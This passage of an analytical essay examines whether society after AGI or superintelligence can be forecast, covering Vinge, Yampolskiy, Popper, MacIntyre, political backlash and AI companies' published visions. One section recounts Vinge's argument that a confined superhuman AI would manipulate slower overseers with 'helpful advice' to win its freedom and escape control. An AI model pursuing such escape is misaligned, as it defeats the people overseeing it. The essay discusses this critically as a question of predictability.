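The hypothesis holds only if several things go as Bostrom supposed. The creators must succeed in giving the system the values they intended, and he acknowledged that a serious mistake could produce something else, such as a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. The system must then keep those values, as he assumed it would, and no one of similar power can be working toward a different outcome. Most people's values are also unlike a quantity to maximise, so a forecaster who knows that someone cares about freedom, family and fairness still doesn't know which state of the world has the most of all three.

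Some mathematical work also supports the idea that the large scale can be predictable when the details are not. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied such processes using cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly change according to simple rules. They found that some irreducible automata become predictable when described more coarsely, because a simpler automaton reproduces their large-scale behaviour.

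Economists rely on something similar when they forecast national income without forecasting individual purchases. The result shows that this can work even when the details can't be calculated. But it doesn't show that a society run by superhuman minds would have such stable totals, or what they would be.

### Who makes the decisions

Vinge argued at most length for the premise that superhuman minds will make the decisions that matter. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that laws against building one would fail, because every advance in automation gives such a strong economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

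Vinge did not expect people to be able to confine such a machine either. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find some "helpful advice" to give the masters that happened to lead to freedom. The alternative is to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

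Nielsen thought this premise highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may be unwilling or unable to control every part of other people's lives. He noted, for example, that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Superintelligent machines might also occupy a niche where they don't compete with people, much as humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species on Earth. Life in the areas left to humans would then be as predictable as before. Vinge found such coexistence plausible, though he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain in the human niche.

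Another participant, Max More, argued that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change much, and would have to work at the pace of slower organisations. This is a better argument for a gradual transition than for lasting human control, because the machines could gain their own factories and money over time. Vinge expected them to have their own infrastructure soon.

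A more important possibility is that people decide on the ends and leave the means to machines. Voters might decide how to tax the owners of AI while a superintelligence designs the power stations. Nobody could predict the designs, but the tax rules would affect how people live at least as much. Vinge's argument about competition applies here too, since a country that waits for its voters may lose to one that doesn't. The strength of the pressure to stop waiting would depend on whether rivals can agree to limit it, and intelligence alone doesn't determine whether they can.

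Human control would remove Vinge's reason for calling the future unknowable, but it wouldn't make the future easy to predict. Human decisions are hard to foresee for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The philosopher Karl Popper argued, for example, that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

"We are the initiators," Vinge wrote, arguing that people are free to set the initial conditions, just as a small push can start a large avalanche. He conceded that the right push might not be obvious. But if the future were wholly unknowable, as the strict event-horizon claim holds, people couldn't try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate what any push would lead to and would have no reason to prefer one to another. Bostrom made this objection in 1998.

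### What Yampolskiy proved

Yampolskiy argues most explicitly that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

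This is the Deep Blue argument extended from chess to everything. It shows that no unaided person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions exactly, but not that every decision is unpredictable. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being able to play at a grandmaster's level. Yampolskiy's contradiction arises only if the person is consistently right, including about the moves that make the grandmaster better than other players.

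The proof also treats predicting a decision as the same as being able to reach it by one's own thinking. If a chess program uses no randomness, someone who runs an exact copy on a second computer can predict every move without understanding any of them or becoming cleverer. The proof therefore doesn't rule out prediction with a machine's help. A copy of a superintelligence would be harder to use this way, because it would need the same information as the original, and it might be as dangerous.

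Yampolskiy doesn't claim more than this about outcomes. He says that unpredictability doesn't rule out better-than-random statistical prediction, and he accepts that people may learn to predict a system's overall results with some confidence without knowing the steps. He also writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which is itself a bold prediction about superintelligence.

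Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with safety, where the steps an AI takes to reach a goal matter greatly. He argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have terrible side effects. A superintelligence that was certain to cure cancer could still do it in a way nobody would have allowed. He concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. The same point applies to describing society, because a correct prediction of the main result can omit most of what people would care about.

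### Statements that survive

The argument rules out specific forecasts of how a superintelligence will pursue its goals, such as what it will invent next or whom it will persuade. It also rules out forecasts of daily life that depend on those details, though a novelist may still describe such a life in fiction.

Superintelligence gives almost no reason to doubt predictions that well-tested physics rules something out, although few of these describe how people will live. Predictions about energy and materials also remain credible if the case for common instrumental aims is sound. A forecast of a total, such as national output, needs separate evidence that the total would be about the same under many different decisions. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends the vaguer claim that people can expect profound change without being able to say what the change will be, which is consistent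 but rules out very little.

Conditional forecasts about goals can be much more concrete. For example, if a superintelligence's goal is that every American household have an income of at least $50,000 in 2025 dollars, and nothing of similar power opposes it, then every household will. This forecast doesn't require knowing how the system would do it. It is doubtful that the condition will hold, because someone must give the system exactly that goal, and people must still be able to say what they would refuse to give up for it.

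Vinge's argument doesn't apply to AI at roughly human level. A society with millions of such systems might be hard to predict, but no harder in principle than one with millions of additional skilled workers. How much this matters depends on how long AI stays at that level. In September 1998, Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very fast transition to superhuman intelligence, and the next most likely was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. In the first case, ordinary forecasting could be applied to society after AGI for perhaps a few weeks, while in the second, Vinge's argument would never apply.

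## Limits set by future knowledge and political choice

Life in 2040 will depend partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet and partly on choices that voters, governments and companies have yet to make. These unknowns limit how concretely anyone can describe a future society. Unlike the event-horizon claim, these limits also apply to a society with human-level AI or no AI.

### Popper's argument

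In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which came out as a book in 1957, Karl Popper set out an argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that supports predictions in the way that physics does.
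5. Historicism, the kind of social science that aims at such predictions, therefore has a mistaken aim.

The second step is the decisive one. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already know it, so it would no longer be tomorrow's discovery. Popper thought this reasoning sound but not a strict proof, and he referred readers to a more complicated proof he had published earlier. There he argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it can finish the prediction only when the results have already arrived. He applied this to whole societies of predictors as well, so a civilisation full of AI forecasters could not predict its own future results either.

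Popper claimed to have refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He conceded that many social predictions are still possible. An economist, for example, can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) make this kind of prediction in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where they calculate what happens to growth and wages if AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

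That qualification withdraws much of step three. Every American who will be over 65 in 2050 is already alive, so forecasters can estimate their number fairly well, although a medical discovery could upset the estimate. The argument does much more to undermine a forecast of how those people will spend their days. It also gets stronger if AI speeds up research. If discoveries came ten times as fast from now on, society in 2040 would depend on about 140 years' worth of discoveries at the present pace instead of 14, even if no machine were cleverer than the best human scientists.

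### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this idea, which he credited to Popper, in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, a person in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel later, because describing it was already inventing it.

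MacIntyre's example works because the speaker describes the wheel by its parts, and so invents it. He could have predicted that within ten years one person would be able to move a stone that now takes ten people. That prediction has a measure and a date, so it could turn out false, and making it doesn't require inventing the wheel. In 1965 I. J. Good likewise described his ultraintelligent machine by what it would do, as the usual definitions of AGI do. So the example doesn't show that nobody can predict AGI, though it does rule out predicting inventions whose purpose nobody can yet express. A farmer in 1700, for instance, could have wished for a faster plough, but not for protection against computer viruses.

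It is harder to predict an invention's political effects without knowing its design and how hard it will be to make. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one, and was right that they would destroy cities. But he imagined that a person could carry enough explosive in a handbag to wreck half a city, and that this would force nations to form a world state. Real bombs needed uranium or plutonium from enormous plants that only governments could afford, so a handful of rival states acquired them.

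The definition of AGI also does not specify how much hardware the system needs. A system that can do any cognitive task might need a data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars, or it might run on a laptop. A government could list and inspect the owners of such data centres, but it could not do this for everyone with a laptop.

A better description of a technology's function might help predict its effects. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* quotes the journalist Derek Thompson on someone who sees an early steam engine in 1780 and calls it a device for pumping water out of coal mines. That is accurate but too narrow. Thompson instead calls it a lever for detaching economic growth from population growth, and says this description would have allowed an eighteenth-century writer to predict the future. He may be right, but a writer in 1780 had little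 evidence for choosing this description over a dozen others. Even with the right description, the writer could have predicted that countries would grow richer, but not whether factory workers would get the vote.

### Decisions, opponents and accidents

MacIntyre counted radical new concepts as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. Another is that people can't predict their own choices while they are still deciding. An observer may guess what someone will decide, but the observer also has undecided choices, and these may affect that decision. For example, a parliament that will vote on robot taxes in 2035 can't know the result now.

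Social life also resembles a game in which each player tries to anticipate what the others anticipate, and has good reason to mislead them. Game theory can handle some of this, but only when the players and the permitted moves are known. MacIntyre objected that real conflicts involve several games at once, so someone may answer a chess move with a tennis shot. His remaining source of unpredictability is accident. King William III of England died in 1702 after his horse stumbled, reportedly on a molehill, which no theory of monarchy could have predicted.

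MacIntyre still thought many things about society were predictable. People keep timetables, catch more colds in winter, and social class affects how much schooling children get. He thought people needed a good deal of predictability to carry out any long-term plan. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have a law of social development, but it doesn't justify refusing every question about the 2040s.

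### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people can also fail because they hear it. Popper's example was a prediction that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believe it will sell on the third day, so the fall comes early. Other forecasts come true because people believe them, as when customers hear a rumour that their bank is about to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast that AGI is close may attract investment that brings it closer, while a forecast of mass unemployment may lead governments to prevent it.

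A public forecast about society can be reliable even if people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that if a forecaster could make a correct forecast in private and knows how people will react to publication, then under fairly general conditions there is also a forecast that remains correct after everyone has read it.

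Suppose, for example, that unemployment will reach 13% if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point above 4% in the published forecast alarms the government enough to lower the outcome by half a point. If *p* is the forecast, the outcome is

13 − 0.5(*p* − 4).

If a forecaster publishes 13%, the forecast will be wrong, because unemployment will reach only 8.5%. A published forecast of 10% will be right, because the government will act just enough to keep unemployment at 10% instead of 13%.

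The general proof applies when the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Unemployment, for example, must lie between 0 and 100%. On a plot of the outcome against the forecast over that range, the curve can't start below the diagonal, where the two are equal, or end above it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

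Political responses to forecasts often change abruptly. Suppose voters secure a ban on job-replacing AI only if the published unemployment forecast is 10% or more, and suppose unemployment will be 5% with the ban and 13% without it. Any forecast below 10% then leads to 13% unemployment, and any forecast of 10% or more leads to 5%, so every possible forecast is wrong. A forecaster could avoid this problem by publishing a probability for each outcome instead of a single figure, provided that the chance of a ban rises smoothly as the forecast becomes more alarming.

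More than one forecast may also be correct. If customers would leave a bank only after a warning, then "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would each come true if published, so the forecaster is in effect choosing between them. The hardest requirement for a forecast about AGI is knowing how people will react. Central banks have decades of experience of how markets respond to their inflation forecasts, but nobody has yet seen an electorate respond to the arrival of AGI.

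### The same AI under different institutions

Suppose a forecaster knew exactly what AI could do in 2040 and how much it would produce. The forecaster would still not know who owned the machines, how governments taxed them or who voted on the rules.

In an invented country of 100 million households, AI has raised national income to $30 trillion a year. Wages make up a fifth of this, and every household earns the same wage. The rest is income from capital, and 1% of households own all the private capital.

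| Arrangement | Typical household's income | Income of a household in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership without redistribution | $60,000 | about $24 million |
| Private ownership, with a 50% tax on capital income that the state shares out equally | $180,000 | about $12.2 million |
| A public fund owns half the capital and pays everyone an equal dividend | $180,000 | about $12.2 million |
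| A public fund owns all the capital and pays everyone an equal dividend | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The technology and total output are the same in every row, but the typical household is five times as rich in the last row as in the first. Everyone has the same income in the two middle rows, but the societies still differ. Whoever runs the public fund, which might be a minister, an elected board or the citizens themselves, can cast half the votes at every company's shareholder meetings.

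The technology leaves this choice open. Britain nationalised its electricity industry in 1948 and sold most of it about forty years later, though the power stations were much the same before and after the sale. Proposals for sharing wealth with everyone after AGI vary enough that Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, uses a taxonomy to sort the main ones. Leicht and Ball, in *Betting on Humans*, don't claim to know whether new kinds of work will emerge, but they say today's policy choices will strongly influence the future of work.

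Karl Marx held nearly the opposite view in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. This is false as a strict rule, since the Soviet Union ran steam engines without capitalists. A weaker version is more plausible, in which technology changes who can bargain with whom, and so which institutions are likely to last. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* points out that the richest plutocrat still needs people to cook and repair machines, and that a dictator needs loyal bodyguards. If machines took over this work, ordinary people could no longer gain anything by refusing to do it. The first row of the table might then be much easier to maintain than the last.

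Technology can also make a familiar institution unworkable. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games, each about two hours long, in which former officials, business leaders and others worked through invented AI crises. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026), the games showed that income-tax revenue shrinks when output grows without employment, just as demand for public spending surges. In the invented country above, a government that taxed only wages could raise at most $6 trillion, a fifth of national income. Owners of capital there might also move their money abroad. The table leaves out this possibility and any effect of taxes on investment.

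An account of the technology rules out some institutions and shows that others would be fragile, but several very different ones remain possible. Forecasting which of these will emerge also requires predicting political choices.

### Voters and the boom

Predictions of fast growth with mass unemployment usually leave out how voters would react. Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford, considers their reaction in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), an essay from Free Systems, the research lab he founded. A recession hurts nearly everyone, including many of the rich, but in the future that AI companies describe, millions would lose their jobs while the economy boomed and a small elite grew enormously rich. Hall expects voters to be furious at being excluded, and thinks they "may well stop the boom from arriving at all".

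Hall predicts that a real populist backlash, with demands for punitive policies, will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame. He bases this threshold, which he calls "obviously arbitrary", on recent estimates that each additional point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so two points could have changed the result in 2024. Hall acknowledges that those estimates come from periods when unemployment and weak growth generally went together, which would not be the case in this scenario.

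He expects the anger to spread well beyond the people who lose their jobs. Research on elections suggests that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, so a plumber with plenty of work may still vote differently because his daughter can't find a first job. Voters might demand bans on AI in particular industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and taxes far heavier than any the companies have proposed.

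Any of these would change the economy that the original forecast described. Someone who predicts 20% unemployment alongside rapid growth is also predicting, usually without saying so, that voters will tolerate it. But the backlash depends on a large rise in unemployment, which may not happen. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment of around 5%, or 6% if AI advanced rapidly. A rise that small might never trigger the backlash. He also reported in May 2026 that AI was not yet among the twenty issues Americans cared about most.

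Companies have offered their own plans to share the gains. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has floated taxes on computing power. Hall doubts that such offers can settle how the gains are shared, because major American social contracts came out of conflict with organised groups, and the people whom AI may displace have not organised yet. In Germany, Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance from above in the 1880s, and much of it lasted, but he did so to weaken a growing socialist movement. His example therefore supports Hall's view that governments respond to pressure more than it supports the companies' hope of acting before any exists.

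Hall's argument is strongest as a reason to doubt forecasts that leave politics out, and much less certain as a forecast of what voters will do. Voters might prefer a large dividend to a ban. They might also fear falling behind China, a problem for which the players in RAND's games found no easy answer.

### Planning without a forecast

A government can prepare without knowing which future is coming by looking for policies that would work tolerably well in several. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined scenarios for the American economy with different combinations of growth, inequality and job loss, and concluded that policies robust across scenarios would be especially valuable.

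Jacobs and Imas (2026), both economists at Google DeepMind, compare eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, whose essays do not represent Google's official view. They judge each policy by whether it gives people agency and democratic power, how well it protects welfare, how feasible it is, and how durable it is across scenarios. Testing for durability avoids relying on a single forecast. Durability needs to be judged separately from the other criteria because a policy can survive every scenario and still leave citizens with no say in how the economy works.

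*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 policy measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. The evaluation was automated, so its results are better treated as structured judgements than as measurements.

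The invented scores below, which run from 0 to 10, illustrate least regret. The last column gives each policy's largest shortfall in any one future, compared with the best policy available in that future.

| Policy | Few jobs disappear | Most jobs disappear | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Public fund that owns most capital | 3 | 9 | 6 |

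The negative income tax scores close to the best policy in both futures, though it is the best in neither. Given these scores, it also has the highest expected score whenever the chance that most jobs disappear is between 25% and about 67%, so officials whose estimates differ within that range could still support the same bill.

It does well in both futures because the payments adjust automatically. Suppose the state guarantees $20,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned. A person with no earnings gets the full amount, someone who earns $30,000 gets $5,000, and the payments stop at $40,000. The state doesn't have to predict how many people will qualify, but it does have to fund the payments. Paying five million people without earnings would cost $100 billion a year, and paying fifty million would cost $1 trillion, while the government was collecting less tax on wages.

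The method also needs more foresight than it seems to. The scores are conditional forecasts of what each policy would do in each future, and the comparison covers only the futures someone thought to include. Popper's argument does not rule out conditional forecasts, but MacIntyre's example of the wheel suggests that the list of futures may be incomplete.

Another approach is to decide in advance which policies to use under which conditions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives priority to expanded unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10%. For unprecedented unemployment, it considers basic income and public wealth funds, with less certainty about the right answers. Hall and RAND both want some measures to start automatically once job losses pass a threshold. The United States already does this on a small scale through its Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment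 payments in states where unemployment is high enough.

Automatic measures respond to what has happened, so they avoid the problem of forecasts changing the outcomes they predict. But they require good statistics, and Hall points out that nobody can yet say precisely how much unemployment AI has caused. A threshold based on all unemployment would be easier to apply, but it would trigger the measures in an ordinary recession.

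Laws like these also make the future somewhat easier to describe. In the Social Security Act of 1935, Congress promised monthly pensions to retired American workers. Someone who read the act that year could have predicted, without foreseeing any inventions, that the federal government would still be paying them ninety years later as long as Congress kept its promise.

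## How technology leaders describe the world after AGI

People who run AI companies learn what their systems can do before almost anyone else, and some have published descriptions of the world they expect those systems to create. Four texts from Anthropic and OpenAI cover most of the subjects that a description of a society needs.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sketches the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, assuming everything goes right. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is about the dangers of the same kind of system.

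The other two come from OpenAI. Sam Altman's short blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describes a gradual transition that people will find "impressive but manageable". *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page policy plan the company published in April 2026, presents its proposals as ideas for a world moving towards superintelligence.

These texts make different kinds of claims. Amodei's 2024 essay mostly presents a vision, with some conditional forecasts. Altman mixes forecasts with reassurance, and OpenAI's plan consists largely of proposals, which don't need probabilities but must specify who would do what.

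### Eighteen claims

The table sorts eighteen claims from the four texts by subject and records whether each includes an amount, a date, a condition and someone who would bring the result about. A dash means the claim has nothing definite under that heading. The selection and the entries are an interpretation, and Amodei and Altman might dispute some of them. The entries for OpenAI's plan follow press summaries, mainly those of The Decoder and Particle.news, in *OpenAI Releases Policy Blueprint Urging Robot Taxes, a Public Wealth Fund*.

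| Subject | Claim | Text | Amount | Date | Condition | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Amodei, 2024 | Millions of copies, 10–100 times human speed | Perhaps as early as 2026 | – | – |
| Capability | AI systems work out new insights | Altman, 2025 | – | 2026 | – | – |
| Capability | AI takes on much longer projects | OpenAI, 2026 | Months of human work | – | Progress continues | – |
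| Medicine | Cancer cases and deaths fall | Amodei, 2024 | 95% or more | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Everything goes right | AI systems that direct research |
| Medicine | People live longer | Amodei, 2024 | To about 150 | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Everything goes right | AI systems that direct research |
| Growth | Developing economies grow fast | Amodei, 2024 | 20% a year | 5–10 years after powerful AI | A great common effort | – |
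| Growth | The economy grows fast | Amodei, 2026 | 10–20% a year | – | Powerful AI | – |
| Growth | The world gets much richer | Altman, 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Distribution | New treatments reach the poorest countries | Amodei, 2024 | Perhaps half of the health benefits | 5–10 years after powerful AI | A great effort | AI companies, governments, charities |
| Distribution | AI displaces entry-level white-collar jobs | Amodei, 2026 | Half | 1–5 years from 2025 | – | – |
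| Distribution | Progressive taxes share the gains | Amodei, 2026 | – | – | High inequality | Governments |
| Distribution | A public wealth fund pays returns to Americans | OpenAI, 2026 | – | – | – | Government and AI companies |
| Government | Democracies gain a lasting lead over autocracies | Amodei, 2024 | – | – | They control the supply of chips | A coalition of democracies |
| Government | Autocrats repress people without needing human enforcers | Amodei, 2026 | – | – | They obtain powerful AI | Autocratic governments, above all China's |
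| Government | Society sets broad limits on how people use AI | Altman, 2025 | – | – | AI reliably does what people want | – |
| Daily life | People still love their families and play games | Altman, 2025 | – | The 2030s | – | – |
| Daily life | People work less for the same pay | OpenAI, 2026 | 32 hours a week | – | – | Employers that run trials |
| Daily life | People find meaning in relationships and hard projects | Amodei, 2024 | – | – | Everything goes right | – |

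The claims about capability, medicine and growth include amounts and dates more often than those about distribution, government and daily life. Of the eight claims in the first group, six include an amount and five include a date. Of the ten in the second, three include an amount and three include a date, and the claims about government include neither. With so few claims, a different selection could change these counts by one or two, though probably not enough to reverse the difference.

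The last column shows the opposite pattern. Six of the ten later claims name a person or institution that would bring the result about, but none of the claims about capability, medicine or growth do. The texts describe AI and wealth as arriving without anyone causing them, whereas taxing, governing and shortening the working week require someone to act.

How concrete a claim is depends on the writer as well as the subject. None of Altman's four claims includes an amount, and both medical claims are Amodei's. A claim about capability can be vague even when it has a date. Altman wrote that robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027, but factory robots have welded cars for decades, so the forecast can't be tested unless it specifies which tasks.

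The condition "everything goes right" makes Amodei's forecast especially hard to test. If cancer deaths fall by only 30%, a defender can answer that something must have gone wrong. Amodei is open about assuming the best case, but he gives no separate way to check whether everything has gone right.

### Numbers for losses and fortunes

Amodei's warning about jobs is the clearest exception to the decline in precision. He gives a definite amount, half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and the longest of his deadlines expires around the end of 2030. However, he doesn't specify a country, and he says in one passage that AI could "displace" these jobs and in another that it "disrupts" them. Only the second verb covers a trainee lawyer who keeps her job but spends the day checking an AI system's drafts.

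The forecast is also about the years of transition. Amodei fears that people who lose such jobs could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass", and writes that it isn't clear where they will go or what they will do. He estimates how many people will lose their jobs but says almost nothing about how they will live afterward.

Amodei is similarly definite about the very rich. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of American national output, which today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers earning revenue of $3 trillion a year and being valued at $30 trillion, with owners' personal fortunes well into the trillions. He gives no matching figure for the typical household. Profits and share prices can be estimated fairly directly from assumed AI sales, but a typical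 household's income also depends on taxes and ownership.

His growth figures changed between the two essays. In 2024 he called 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology. There was a precedent for part of this, since several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. In 2026 he recalled having suggested that sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible, but he left out the restriction to developing countries. The restriction matters because poor countries can grow fast by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, while rich countries have much less to copy.

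Amodei's 2024 version is precise enough to check. He puts output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, and writes that growth of 20% a year would raise it to China's present level within five to ten years. China's is about $13,000. At that rate, the African figure would be about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year estimate is about right. If the 20% refers to the whole economy and the population keeps growing by about 2.5% a year, output per person would still be below $10,000 after ten years. The claim is reasonable as a rough description of what very fast growth could do, but a little too optimistic as stated. Altman's remark that the world will be "getting so much richer so quickly" can't be checked in this way because it contains no figures.

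### What limits the returns to intelligence

Most of Amodei's more definite claims come from a method that others could use, and that method partly explains why he gives numbers for only some subjects.

He starts by rejecting two extreme views. One is that superior intelligence would solve every scientific and practical problem within days. The other is that it would add very little, because data or social obstacles already set the pace. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine, and the answer depends on what else it has. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, how soon, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful? He lists five things that could:

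- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
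- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears slow down technologies that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

The list matters because steps that AI can't shorten limit how much it can speed up a whole project. Suppose a research project takes four years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, that part takes about two weeks, but the project still takes more than a year. That is slightly less than five times as fast as before, and greater intelligence could not push it past five times without also shortening the wait.

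Amodei expects intelligence to shorten some of the waits in the long run. For example, researchers might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what they once had to learn from live animals. He therefore expects the other factors to hold AI back severely at first and less over time, except for physical laws, which stay fixed.

He works this out most fully for biology. By his estimate, biologists make roughly one major discovery a year that opens up a whole field, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He then gives reasons to think a shortage of talent limits how often they happen. The same small group of researchers makes many of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize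 they could use it to edit genes. Several began as cheap side projects, so money wasn't the main obstacle.

From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Ten a year for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take human biologists 50 to 100 years. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a hundred teams could avoid some of the waiting by working on a hundred projects in parallel. But some discoveries need earlier ones, and experiments take time, so he is very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year.

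Amodei's estimate allows about a year per drug for clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to show any effect, while regulators approved the Covid vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

A critic can attack this argument at a particular step, which is a considerable merit. The weakest step is probably the evidence about past discoveries. It includes CRISPR, which in hindsight someone could have used sooner, but leaves out the talented people who spent those 25 years on ideas that looked just as promising and led nowhere. If there were many of them, more talent would also produce more dead ends, and the gain would be smaller than tenfold.

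The argument from faster discovery to particular cures is weaker. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. The 95% reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years. Reaching it sooner would require treatments better than the trend implies, such as drugs tailored to each tumour's genome. He acknowledges that he has no rigorous method for his list of cures and expects to be wrong about details.

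Amodei's figure for lifespan also relies on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so a century of similar progress in a decade would raise it to 150. Most of the earlier gain came from preventing child deaths, and Amodei concedes that slowing aging is a different problem. He adds in a footnote that people might not know within the ten years whether they had succeeded. The claim specifies an amount and a date, but nobody could check it on that date because no one would have had time to reach 150.

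Amodei's method supports weaker predictions outside medicine. He is less confident about economic development because it is very complex and involves many human constraints, and he doubts that even powerful AI could plan a whole economy. His method can't establish even the direction of AI's effect on government, because intelligence helps all sides of a political conflict. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and thinks its use in propaganda and surveillance may favour autocrats.

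Distribution is a different kind of problem, because people often disagree about who should get what. Even an adviser smart enough to work out how a tax on AI profits would affect investment can't make shareholders and everyone else want the same tax.

### Compressed centuries and swimming in lakes

The texts share several ways of talking about change, and some of them make a claim sound fuller than it is.

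Technology leaders most often describe the world after AGI as a long period of progress compressed into a short one. Amodei writes of a "compressed 21st century", and Altman of a decade's research in a year or a month. This kind of description is informative when people know what progress would consist of. They can imagine another century of falling cancer deaths, for example, happening sooner. It is less informative about politics. In the twentieth century, women gained the vote in most countries, but the most murderous dictatorships in history also arose, so a century of political change in ten years could lead to very different societies.

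Altman writes that if a decade of research can be done in a year or a month, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". The first would be a tenfold acceleration and the second 120-fold, and his conclusion follows from either. He uses the same words a few paragraphs later about robots that build more robots.

Altman, Amodei and OpenAI all compare AI with industrialisation but draw different lessons. Altman cites the job changes after the Industrial Revolution as a reason to expect that people will find new things to do. He imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at modern jobs and thinking they are games. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's plan compares the coming changes to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments rewrote the social contract after industrialisation. That comparison implies that the gains won't spread without new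 laws.

Amodei gives the most detailed account of how workers moved to new jobs when machines replaced them, and he thinks AI will probably break this pattern. About 250 years ago, he writes, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines first made farmers more productive and then replaced most of them, and the workers moved to factories and later to offices. He gives four reasons why this may not happen again. AI is improving much faster than farm machinery did. It can do such a wide range of mental work that it will also be good at the new jobs. It seems to match the abilities of the least able workers first, and they can't easily become more able by retraining. And when a gap in its skills leaves work for humans, companies train the next model to fill the gap.

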